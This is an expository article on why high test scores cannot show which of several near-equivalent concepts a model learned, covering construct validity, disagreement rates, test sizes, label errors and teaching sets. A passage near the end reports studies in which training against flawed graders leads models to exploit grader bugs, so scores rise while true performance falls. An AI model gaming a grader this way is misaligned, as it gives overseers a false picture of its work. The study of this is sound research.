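# Measuring whether a model learned the intended concept when similar concepts give almost the same predictions

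## What a classification test is meant to show

Classification is the task of sorting inputs into categories. A spam filter, for example, sorts emails into spam and ordinary mail. In machine learning, developers collect training examples, which are inputs already marked with the right category, or label. An algorithm then adjusts a model until its labels match the ones given, so nobody writes the sorting rule by hand.

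A model could match its training examples by storing them, so developers hold back some labelled inputs and run the model on them after training. These are the test examples, and the share that the model labels correctly is its held-out accuracy. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) traces the convention in AI research to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, adopted it. Many projects divide the data into a training set, a validation set for checks during development, and a test set for the final score (Engelmann and Nissenbaum, 2025, *Countering Privacy Nihilism*). Developers treat that score as an unbiased estimate of how well the model will do in use.

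The estimate holds for inputs from the test distribution, which is the source of the test items together with the probability of each item. If all the test emails come from one company, a high score is good evidence that the model will do well on more of that company's emails, and weaker evidence that it will do well on emails from elsewhere.

People usually also want to conclude from a high score that the model has learned the intended concept, which is the rule for sorting inputs that the task's designers have in mind. A rival concept is a different rule that gives the same labels on all or nearly all of the inputs under consideration. A model that sorts by a rival concept gets the same or nearly the same score, so the score alone cannot show which concept the model learned.

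### Extension and grounds

A small example makes the difficulty easier to see. The inputs are strings of five words, such as "river shoe lizard cloud pear". The intended concept is "contains the word 'lizard'", where the word has to stand alone and in lower case. (The example is adapted from ArticulateRules, a collection of simple text rules that Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) introduced in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*) Four other rules resemble it:

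- "starts with 'lizard'"
- "contains those letters, even inside 'lizards'"
- "contains 'lizard' in any mix of capitals"
- "contains 'lizard' or the made-up word 'zyrpluk'"

| Input | Contains the word | Starts with it | Contains the letters | Any capitals | Or 'zyrpluk' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lizard river shoe cloud pear | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| river shoe lizard cloud pear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
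| river shoe lizards cloud pear | no | no | yes | no | no |
| river shoe LIZARD cloud pear | no | no | no | yes | no |
| river shoe zyrpluk cloud pear | no | no | no | no | yes |
| river shoe stone cloud pear | no | no | no | no | no |

The set of inputs that a concept covers is its extension. The five rules have different extensions over all possible strings, but some may have the same extension over a particular test distribution. Suppose the test takes its words from a list of 1,000 common lower-case words that includes 'lizard' but not 'lizards' or any invented words, and half the test strings contain 'lizard' once, at a random position. Then the rules about letters, capitals and 'zyrpluk' all score 100%. The rule "starts with 'lizard'" scores only 60%, because it is right on every string without the word and on a fifth of those with it. If 'lizard' always came first in the strings that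 contain it, that rule would score 100% too.

A concept's grounds are the features that the sorting depends on. Two systems can have the same extension but different grounds. One program might compare each of the five words with 'lizard'. Another might store a list of every string over the 1,000-word vocabulary that contains 'lizard', about five trillion of them, and look up each input. Both programs give the same label to every string over that vocabulary, but only the first does so by checking whether one of the words is 'lizard'.

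### From a high score to a learned concept

The usual inference runs as follows.

1. The model scored highly on held-out examples.
2. Only a learner of the intended concept would score highly on them.
3. So the model learned the intended concept.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Careful testing can establish premise 1, so the argument depends mainly on premise 2. That premise is easy to confuse with the weaker claim that a learner of the intended concept *would* score highly, which is true but does not imply the conclusion. Premise 2 is false of the lower-case test above, because a model that looks for the letters scores 100%, and so does a model that would accept 'zyrpluk'.

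Probability gives the same result. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if one of them made the evidence more likely than the other did:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(score if the model uses the word) / P(score if the model uses the letters)

Both rules guarantee a perfect score here, so the fraction equals 1 and the odds don't change. An evaluator who thought the word rule was ten times as likely as the letter rule before the test should still think so afterward, however many items the test had.

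A perfect score on 100 items still rules out guessing, because a model that flipped a coin would get them all right only about once in 10^30 attempts. It also rules out the rule "starts with 'lizard'" if the word's position varied across the items. The remaining candidates are the rules that agree with the intended concept on every test item.

### Three readings of "it learned the concept"

"The model learned the concept" can mean any of three things, each a stronger claim than the last, and ample evidence for one may not support another at all.

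In the narrow sense, a model has learned a concept if it gives the same labels as that concept on the test distribution. Held-out accuracy is the right evidence for this, provided there are many test items and the model has not seen them before. A model that relies on a similar concept, such as one that only matches letters, also counts as having learned the intended concept in this sense if its labels agree. The main threat is leakage of test items into the training data. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) cites GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Scores dropped significantly when researchers wrote new problems of the same kind, probably because models had seen some of the originals.

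Under the wide reading, the model gives the same labels as the intended concept over some stated wider range, such as every five-word string in any mix of capitals, including strings with plurals and invented words. The range has to be stated because otherwise it is unclear which failures count. The evidence has to come from across that range, including the parts where rival concepts give different labels.

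*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) describes an evaluation of this kind. Its problems describe a line of people through shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and then ask whether one person is in front of another. The number of people can grow without changing the rule, and each problem has a reworded twin ("Bob is behind Amy") with the same answer. A model meets the paper's condition only if it answers every version correctly across the whole family of problems. With 1,024 people in the line, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original problems right. It got both twins right in only 56.8% of pairs, exactly one right in 32.7%, and neither in 10.5%. Average accuracy over those pairs is about 73% (56.8 plus half of 32.7), which doesn't show how often rewording changed the model's answer.

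A later model, GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, did much better, giving matching answers to 99.4% of pairs, pooled over line lengths up to 1,024. With 2,048 people in line, it scored 94.0% on the original wording and 65.0% on the reworded one, but these problems were also presented differently, so length may not be the only cause. Jiang and Zhai point out that a finite experiment can expose failures on the wide reading but cannot prove that a model succeeds over the whole range.

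The grounds reading is that the model sorts inputs by the same features as the intended concept. Correct labels cannot establish this, even on a wide range of inputs, because different features can pick out the same inputs. The line problems are an example. Every question concerns the two people at the ends of the line, and each of them appears in just one statement. If that statement puts Amy in front of somebody, Amy must be at the front. A model can therefore answer every question in the family, at any length, from a single statement, without linking statements together. Questions about people in the middle would expose the shortcut, but the family has none. Sherburn and colleagues use 'lizard' and 'zyrpluk' to make the same point, that a model can match a rule perfectly, even on inputs designed to trip it up, without using that rule. Evidence about grounds must include more than correct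 answers, such as the rule the model states or the computation inside it.

Which reading matters depends on the purpose. The narrow reading is enough for someone operating a filter whose inputs never change. Anyone who wants to predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs needs the wide reading, with a range that covers those inputs. A claim that a model reasons in a certain way is about the grounds on which it classifies.

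### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, which is observed behaviour such as the number of right answers on a test, from competence, which is the underlying ability. Noam Chomsky drew the distinction in 1965 to separate knowledge of a language from its use. Performance can overstate or understate competence. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the examples of a student who does well by cheating and a knowledgeable student who fails because of anxiety.

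Definitions of competence differ. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone's account, on which competence consists of "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity", which is very close to the grounds reading. Millière and Rathkopf define it as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a similar definition from the philosophers Harding and Sharadin, on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". By either of these last two definitions, the look-up program seems to be competent at the 'lizard' task, at least within its own vocabulary. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about its competence, if one means the grounds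 and the other means reliable success.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found the gap in both directions in one experiment. The researchers used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Each puzzle is based on a simple concept such as "inside and outside". They asked three models, all since superseded, to produce the new grid and state the rule. They then judged by hand whether the rule captured the intended concept.

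With the grids in text form, OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% for people working from pictures. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that missed the intended concept, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because roughly a fifth of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead collected the colour codes that appeared least often and returned the second smallest code, which happened to be the right answer.

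When the same grids were given as images, the gap reversed. The o3 model stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2%. Accuracy overstated the model's grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were text and understated it when they were images. A model that grasps a concept can still fail a test for mundane reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions models that assign the right probabilities to the possible answers but cannot reply in the format the test requires. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers readily use the distinction to discount a language model's successes but seldom to excuse its failures.

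### Construct validity

Psychologists also face this problem, because nobody can observe anxiety or intelligence directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses "construct" for an attribute that a test is meant to measure but that no single observation defines. A test has construct validity to the extent that its scores support claims about the construct.

In their worked example, two rival concepts could explain scores on a test X. The scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) X might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic aspiration, with ambitious students sweating more because failure matters more to them. The single correlation fits both interpretations. Further studies then find that X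 correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.55 with the loss of mental efficiency under painful electric shocks, but hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or values. Aspiration should correlate with those last three, so the weak correlations are evidence against it and make anxiety the better interpretation.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, distinguished the two kinds of evidence needed here. A test has convergent validity if it agrees with independent ways of measuring the same trait. It has discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of other traits. Their classic example of a failure is a test of social intelligence that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts, on memory for faces, sense of humour and recognition of mental states, correlated with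 one another at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the corresponding part of a test of general mental alertness. The data therefore gave no reason to think that the social intelligence test measured a separate ability.

Researchers still disagree about how much a claim of construct validity commits them to. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts. On Denny Borsboom's causal account, which resembles the grounds reading, a test is valid only if the attribute exists in the test-taker and causes the differences in scores. On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence justifies the particular conclusions that people draw from the scores. Cronbach and Meehl's account defines a construct by a network of expected relations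 to other constructs and to observations, and a test is valid if its correlations fit that network. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute. Borsboom objects that correlations of any size are not enough to establish validity. The objection seems right for near-equivalent concepts, because two concepts that give almost the same labels will produce almost the same scores, and therefore almost the same correlations with everything else.

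Many benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, fall well short of any of these accounts. Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They cut these to 2,189 by keyword, to 522 with an automated screen, and to 445 by reading them, keeping papers that introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one. Twenty-nine experts then answered 21 questions about each paper. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, and 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used error estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. These percentages are approximate, since two reviewers coding the same 46 papers reached only moderate agreement (0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

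One of the review's examples shows how the choice of test items can introduce a rival explanation. AIME, an American mathematics exam, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark of AIME questions therefore cannot distinguish a model that calculates well in general from one that calculates well only with convenient numbers.

The review also found that 35.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with others on a similar subject. Agreement between benchmarks is convergent evidence, but it may not show that the new benchmark measures the intended concept. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) imagine a new intelligence benchmark supported only by the fact that models that do well on older benchmarks also do well on it. If the older benchmarks did not measure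 intelligence, the agreement counts against the new one.

Kearns tried to quantify construct validity using public results for 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles, from logical deduction to sarcasm detection. The average rank correlation between two puzzle sets was 0.64, or 0.48 after adjusting for model size. Convergence is much easier to find in data like these than discrimination. When Kearns fitted a standard factor model, which explains many scores by a few hidden quantities, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation the puzzle sets shared, and that factor rose with model size.

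Kearns therefore proposed a model in which size influences several hidden capabilities, and these influence the scores along an S-shaped curve, with room for measurement error. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single large factor had been a stand-in for size. The results support this less firmly than they seem to, because a version with the S-shaped curve and no size term gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Most of the change from a single large factor apparently came from the curve.

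Kearns also hid each puzzle set in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it from the other 18. The average squared error was 1.156 for the new method, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. The new method beat the existing one on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error was far from statistically significant (p = 0.637).

Another limit is that even with better data, correlational methods would not show whether a particular model sorts by the word 'lizard' or by its letters. They compare scores across many models to find what a test measures in general, whereas this question requires looking at how one model labels particular strings. If no test string contains 'lizards', both rules score 100%, and correlations between that score and other benchmarks cannot distinguish them. A test can distinguish them only if the disagreement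 rate, the probability that the two concepts give a test item different labels, is above zero.

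## How often near-equivalent concepts disagree

The disagreement set of two concepts is the set of inputs they label differently, and the disagreement rate, ε, is the probability that a test item falls in that set. Researchers use the same definitions in active learning, the study of algorithms that choose which examples to have labelled. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019), for example, gives both.

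How often two concepts disagree depends on the input distribution as well as the concepts, so calling them "99% the same" is meaningful only if the distribution is named. On the earlier test, where half the strings contain 'lizard' at a random position, "starts with 'lizard'" scored 60%, so it disagrees with "contains 'lizard'" on 40% of items. If the word always came first, ε would be zero. The rule that only matches letters has an ε of zero in both cases, but if 'lizards' replaced 'lizard' in a tenth of the strings that contain it, that rule would disagree with the intended concept on 5% of items.

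### What the rate implies for scores

Suppose an evaluator scores one model twice, first with the intended concept's labels as the answer key and then with the rival's, and that all labels are yes or no. Outside the disagreement set the two keys are identical, so each item adds the same amount to both scores. Inside it, the model's answer matches exactly one key. If s is the share of the disagreement set on which the model matches the intended concept, then

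score on intended − score on rival = sε − (1 − s)ε = (2s − 1)ε

Since s lies between 0 and 1, the two scores differ by at most ε. A model that is 97% accurate on the intended concept is therefore between 95% and 99% accurate on a rival with ε = 2%. It reaches 99% if it gives the rival's label on every disagreement item, and it then fits the rival better than the intended concept. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) uses the general form of this bound, a triangle inequality: the disagreement rate between two rules is at most the sum of their disagreement rates with any third rule.

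But similar scores do not imply a small ε. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 94.42% accuracy and hardly differed in underlying quality. The quarter that did best on one half of the test images beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 percentage points. Yet earlier work that Jordan cites found that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each one errs, which here would be on 5% to 6% of images.

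### How many random items a test needs

A random item misses the disagreement set with probability 1 − ε, so n independent items all miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, that figure has to fall to 5%, which takes about 3/ε items. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through the same arithmetic for rare harmful outputs. Read for disagreements, the results are:

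| Disagreement rate | Chance that 250 items contain none | 520 items | 2,100 items | 10,000 items | Items for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |

Seven of the eight safety test sets that Kaur examined have at least 299 items, but the largest has only 2,100. An evaluator who can write items specifically to find disagreements needs far fewer than one who samples at random.

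The same formula can be solved for the disagreement rate. If the model gives the intended label on all of n random items, it could still disagree with the intended concept on up to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of items, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a test of n items would find no disagreements one time in twenty. The limit is about 1% for 300 items, 0.57% for 520 and 0.14% for 2,100.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small drug trials. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take it with a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, a doctor can conclude with 90% confidence only that the rate of hearing loss with the treatment is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from so few patients that a treatment is harmless, even if none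 of them is harmed.

A test in which every string is labelled as intended can also fail to rule out many similar rules. For example, there are 999 rules of the form "contains 'lizard' but not 'river'", one for each other word on the list of 1,000. Each disagrees with the intended concept on only about 0.2% of strings, so after 300 random strings, all labelled as intended, about 548 of the 999 rules would still fit. But every string that contains 'lizard' also contains other words, so at least one of these rules disagrees with the intended concept on it. Together, these disagreements cover half the distribution. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, call the inputs on which at least two members of a set of rules differ its region of disagreement, a term that *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) credits to a 2007 paper by Hanneke.

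All these figures assume independent items. Many benchmarks contain families of items built from one template, and a model that gets one member right will probably get the others right. Kaur applies a standard correction, dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With 25 items per family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. A test of 300 such items is then equivalent to about 88 independent ones, and the limit after a clean run rises from 1% to roughly 3.3%. Kaur treats this kind of substitution as a rough guide and recommends modelling the correlation directly.

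### Models that make mistakes

So far each answer has revealed the model's rule exactly. Suppose instead that the model makes random errors on 10% of items, whichever concept it follows. Items that both concepts label the same way still leave the odds between them unchanged. On a discriminating item, which the two concepts label differently, a model with the intended concept gives the intended label 90% of the time and a model with the rival concept gives it 10% of the time. Each answer with the intended label therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the intended concept by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Starting from even odds, two such answers raise the odds to 81 to 1, while one answer each way leaves them even.

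Kaur finds the same factor for an attack that has a 90% chance of drawing harmful output from an unsafe model and a 10% chance from a safe one. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is safe increase ninefold. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both kinds of model provides no evidence of safety when it fails.

Each answer is weaker evidence when the model slips more often. At a slip rate of 30%, the factor falls to 7/3, and it takes six net answers to pass 81 to 1. At 50%, the answers provide no information. These calculations also assume that the slips are independent. If a model misreads capital letters in the same way every time, ten test items in capitals provide little more evidence than one.

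Overall accuracy makes poor use of this evidence. With ε = 1% and a 10% slip rate, a model that learned the intended concept scores 90% on the intended key, and one that learned the rival scores 89.2%. Telling these scores apart takes about 8,900 random items, if the evaluator accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 20% risk of missing a real difference. It also requires knowing the slip rate exactly. Three discriminating items do better, because the majority of the three answers matches the concept the model learned 97.2% of the time. A random sample of about 630 items has a 95% chance of including at least three discriminating items.

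Statisticians handle comparisons of this kind with McNemar's test, which compares two measurements made on the same items. Here the measurements are the model's results under the two answer keys. If b items are right only under the intended key and c only under the rival's, the test statistic is

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and the evaluator compares it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses this version to compare two ways of scoring the same models. Items with the same result under both measurements drop out, because they carry no information about a difference. With yes-or-no labels, the items that remain are exactly those in the disagreement set.

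With few disagreement items, an exact calculation is better. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) gives an example with two methods and 20 problems. Both methods succeed or both fail on 11 problems, so the calculation uses only the other 9. The first method solves 8 of those and the second solves 1. If each method were equally likely to win any of the 9, a split at least this uneven would happen 3.9% of the time. That figure would be the same if the 9 disagreements came from a test of 20,000 items. With five or fewer disagreements, the figure can't fall below the usual 5% threshold, even if one method wins them all.

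At a slip rate of 10%, an 8-to-1 split multiplies the odds for the intended concept over the rival by 9^7, or about 4.8 million. This looks like much stronger evidence than the 3.9% from McNemar's test because the two methods make different comparisons. McNemar's test compares the data with what we would expect from a model that matches each key equally often on the disputed items. The odds calculation assumes that the model learned one of the two concepts, and it compares the intended concept with a rival that would have produced nearly the opposite pattern.

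*PolyRoute* (2026) estimates that if two systems differ on a share d of n items, the smallest accuracy gap a paired test can detect is about 3.42 × √(d/n). This assumes a 1% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. On that benchmark's 322-item test, the top five fine-tuned systems differ on 3.6% of items on average, so the smallest detectable gap is about 3.6 points. The largest gap between any two of them is 2.8 points. If two concepts disagree on a share ε of items, their scores differ by at most ε. Even when the gap is that large, detecting it takes at least 11.7/ε random items, which is 1,170 at ε = 1% and 11,700 at 0.1%. The approximation is rough at these sizes because the concepts would disagree on only about a dozen of the items.

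### Errors in the answer key

The answer key may also be wrong. Suppose 2% of the labels in a 10,000-item test are wrong, at random, and ε is 0.1%. About 200 items have wrong labels, and about 10 items are in the disagreement set. A model that follows the intended concept perfectly scores 98.0%, and one that follows the rival concept perfectly scores 97.9%. The number of wrong labels would vary by chance by about 14 from one such test set to another, which is more than the 10 items that separate the two concepts. Of the rival-concept model's roughly 210 apparent errors, about 200 would be mistakes in the key.

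Labelling errors do the most damage when the cases of interest are rare. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) simulated diagnostic systems for a disease that 10% of patients had, using labels with errors typical of a language model. The errors distorted the measured share of sick patients detected more than that of healthy patients cleared. This is because healthy patients far outnumber sick ones. If 100 patients in 1,000 are ill and the labeller wrongly marks 5% of the healthy ones as ill, it adds 45 false cases to the 100 real ones.

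Unlike random errors, systematic labelling errors can favour the rival concept. If the people who write the labels treat 'lizards' as 'lizard', their labels match the rival concept on exactly the items where the two concepts disagree, and a model that learned the intended concept is marked wrong on them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that systematic errors were the most common kind in the items it flagged. Some benchmarks mark a response as correct because it meets a surface constraint, even though another response serves the request better. Others copied wrong labels from older benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and repeated them across many variants.

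Labeling errors can affect some kinds of system more than others. Lexicographers corrected 211 labels in a standard 4,861-item benchmark for choosing the right dictionary sense of a word. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that this correction raised the scores of leading language models by 1.7 to 3.8 points without any change in their answers, while older systems trained specifically for the task gained 0.3 to 0.7. The language models had often already given the answers that the lexicographers later chose.

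An evaluator who has a particular rival concept in mind can avoid much of this trouble by checking only the labels in the disagreement set. In the example above, that means checking 10 items instead of 10,000. For a rule as simple as "contains 'lizard'", a short program can label every item correctly.

### Whether a rare difference matters

If two concepts disagree on one input in a thousand, it may not matter which of them a model learned. Users of a spam filter need the right labels on the emails they receive, not on every possible string of characters, so a rival concept that is equivalent to the intended one on those emails serves them equally well. The bound on scores supports this, since replacing the intended concept with the rival lowers accuracy by at most ε.

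Safety engineers reason in a similar way. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes a method in which engineers model how often an AI system will meet each kind of situation, set a tolerable probability of failure, and calculate how many random test cases they need to show that the system fails less often than that. If the available test cases have the wrong mix of situations, the engineers re-weight the results to match the modelled frequencies. By this standard, a rival whose ε is well below the tolerable failure rate is good enough, and looking for further differences is a waste of effort.

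This argument is sound for the distribution it starts from, but ε can rise when the inputs change. On a test without plurals, ε = 0 for the word rule and the letter rule, and this stops being true once users type 'lizards'. Re-weighting cannot correct for a kind of input that the test never included. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that two problems can agree on everything observed in the original data and still require different labels on new inputs. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which a test almost never samples some region and real use almost always falls inside it. A test with no failures then places no limit on the failure rate in use.

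Ben-David and colleagues show that, for any two concepts in a given class, the disagreement rate can change between two distributions by at most half of a quantity called the HΔH-divergence. This bound follows almost directly from the definition of the divergence, which is twice the largest such change for any pair in the class. An evaluator can estimate the divergence from unlabelled samples if the class has limited complexity. If the class contains two concepts that agree on all the old inputs and disagree on all the new ones, ε can go from 0 to 1.

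Test and deployment inputs often differ. Kaur compared the prompts in two widely used safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Those queries represent ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attacks.

Rare disagreements can also do a lot of harm when a model handles many queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. At ε = 0.1%, a billion queries contain a million disagreements. Whether that matters depends on the consequences of each one, and Kaur shows how the consequences determine the size of the test. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe,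 and releasing an unsafe one is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. A test with no failures then has to shift the odds by a factor of 100 to justify release. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of inputs and a safe one on 0.5%, this takes 915 items. If the rates are 0.01% and 0.005%, it takes 92,097.

Disagreements are most serious when a person or algorithm searches for them, because a search can quickly find errors that random sampling misses. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), networks learned to tell points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. Some became so accurate that a million random points were too few to estimate their error rate. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) reports that one made no errors on 20 million points, but its error rate could still be as high as about one in 6.7 million at 95% confidence. A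 theorem in *Adversarial Spheres* shows that if a model misclassifies even a small constant fraction of the sphere, most points on it are close to an error. The proof relies on the geometry of high-dimensional spheres, so the theorem does not directly apply to text.

Training can be a search of this kind too. When an automatic grader scores a model's answers and training rewards high scores, training optimises for "answers the grader accepts", a rival concept to "correct answers". The two may agree on nearly all of the model's initial answers. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of graders for robots, explains that this agreement is weak evidence because evaluators measure it before anything has searched for the grader's mistakes, and training then pushes the model towards inputs that the grader scores too highly. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that each type of grader bug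 lets through a recognisable family of wrong answers, and that even a simple learning algorithm could find and exploit them.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the effect by training the same model against different graders while an exact grader tracked the true score. Training against the exact grader raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Training against a grader that was too lenient lowered the true score to 0.667, although that grader's final score was 0.940. Another flawed grader gave the model a final score of only 0.619, but the true score rose to 0.875. Such disagreements therefore do harm mainly when the grader is too generous about something the model can learn to do.

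The objection holds if the inputs keep coming from the distribution that the evaluator sampled, the total harm from the expected disagreements is tolerable, no person or process is searching for those disagreements, and the claim is about the model's labels rather than its reasons for them. A program that sorts a closed archive of old emails into folders can meet all four conditions. A spam filter usually can't, because spammers rewrite their messages until they get through. Even for the archive, an evaluator would have to check about 3,000 random emails and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is below 0.1%.

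## When test answers identify a single concept

An error-free test on 3,000 random emails limits how often a filter departs from the intended concept, but many rules could still fit all 3,000 answers. Whether answers can single out one rule depends on the candidate class, which is the set of concepts that an evaluator treats as possible explanations of a model's answers. The version space is the part of that class that fits every answer so far. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching*, define it the same way for a learner that keeps every hypothesis consistent with its examples. A concept is identifiable if the available kind of evidence can rule out every other member of the class.

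Suppose the candidate class contains the five 'lizard' rules, and the model applies its rule without error. If it labels "river shoe lizard cloud pear" yes, that eliminates the rule "starts with 'lizard'" and leaves four. The string "river lizards LIZARD zyrpluk pear" can eliminate three more. It doesn't contain 'lizard' as a separate lower-case word, so the word rule gives no, but the other three rules give yes, each because of a different word. If the model labels it no, only the word rule remains, so two items are enough to identify it within this class.

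### Rivals that more data can and cannot remove

Some rivals differ from the intended concept on items that the test could draw but hasn't drawn yet. The rule "contains 'lizard' but not 'river'" disagrees with the word rule on about 0.2% of the earlier test strings. A sample of about 1,500 random strings has a 95% chance of including at least one disagreement. An evaluator who keeps sampling will therefore almost certainly rule out this rival eventually.

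Other rivals differ from the intended concept only on items that can never appear in the test, as the letter rule does when the test's vocabulary has no plurals. To rule these out, the evaluator has to change the source of the items. Quine (1960) gives a similar example in *Word and Object*. An American five-cent coin had a Native American's head on the front and a buffalo on the back, so every genuine "Indian nickel" was also a "buffalo nickel". No sample of genuine coins, however large, could show whether a person was sorting by the head or by the buffalo. An evaluator could find out by using a coin with the head and a different back, which Quine notes someone could make illegally.

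Finally, two rules may give the same answer on every possible input but for different reasons, like the word-comparing program and the look-up program. In learning theory they count as a single concept, because a concept is defined by the labels it gives to inputs. More data of the same kind therefore helps rule out only those rival concepts that give a different answer on some input the test could have included but by chance did not.

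### How few items can be enough

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, consider a teacher who conveys a concept by choosing labelled examples. The examples form a teaching set if the concept is the only one in the class that fits them. The teaching dimension of a concept is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a class is the largest of any concept in it. An evaluator can use a teaching set as a test by showing a model the inputs without the labels. If the model labels them all correctly, the intended concept is the only one in the class that fits its answers.

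One of Goldman and Kearns's constructions shows that confirming a suspected concept can take fewer items than finding an unknown one. The candidates are eight concepts of the form "feature i is present", with i from 0 to 7. An evaluator who suspects feature 5 can present an object that has only that feature. A yes confirms the suspicion in one item, because the other seven concepts all label the object no. But a no still leaves those seven candidates.

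An evaluator who doesn't suspect any particular concept does better with three objects: one with features 4, 5, 6 and 7, one with 2, 3, 6 and 7, and one with 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each concept gives these objects a different pattern of labels. For feature 5, the pattern is yes, no, yes. Two objects would be too few to tell the concepts apart, because two yes-or-no answers can form only four patterns.

The long 'lizard' string has the same weakness as the object with a single feature. A "no" eliminates three rival rules at once, but a "yes" would eliminate only the word rule and leave open which of the three rivals the model was following.

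Larger classes can also be easy to test if their members have enough structure. Goldman and Kearns work out the case of rules that require several features to be present or absent. Suppose a spam rule may depend on five features of an email: whether the sender is known, whether there is a link, whether there is an attachment, whether it arrived at night, and whether it asks for money. Each feature can be required, forbidden or irrelevant, so there are 3^5 = 243 rules. The intended concept is "unknown sender, with a link, asking for money". Five emails confirm it:

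| Sender | Link | Attachment | At night | Asks for money | Intended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unknown | yes | no | no | yes | spam |
| unknown | yes | yes | yes | yes | spam |
| known | yes | no | no | yes | not spam |
| unknown | no | no | no | yes | not spam |
| unknown | yes | no | no | no | not spam |

If the model marks both of the first two emails as spam, its rule within this class can't depend on attachments or the time of day. Each of the other three emails differs from the first in one feature, so a change of label shows that the feature matters. In general, identifying a rule with r relevant features out of n takes r + 2 items, or n + 1 if every feature is relevant.

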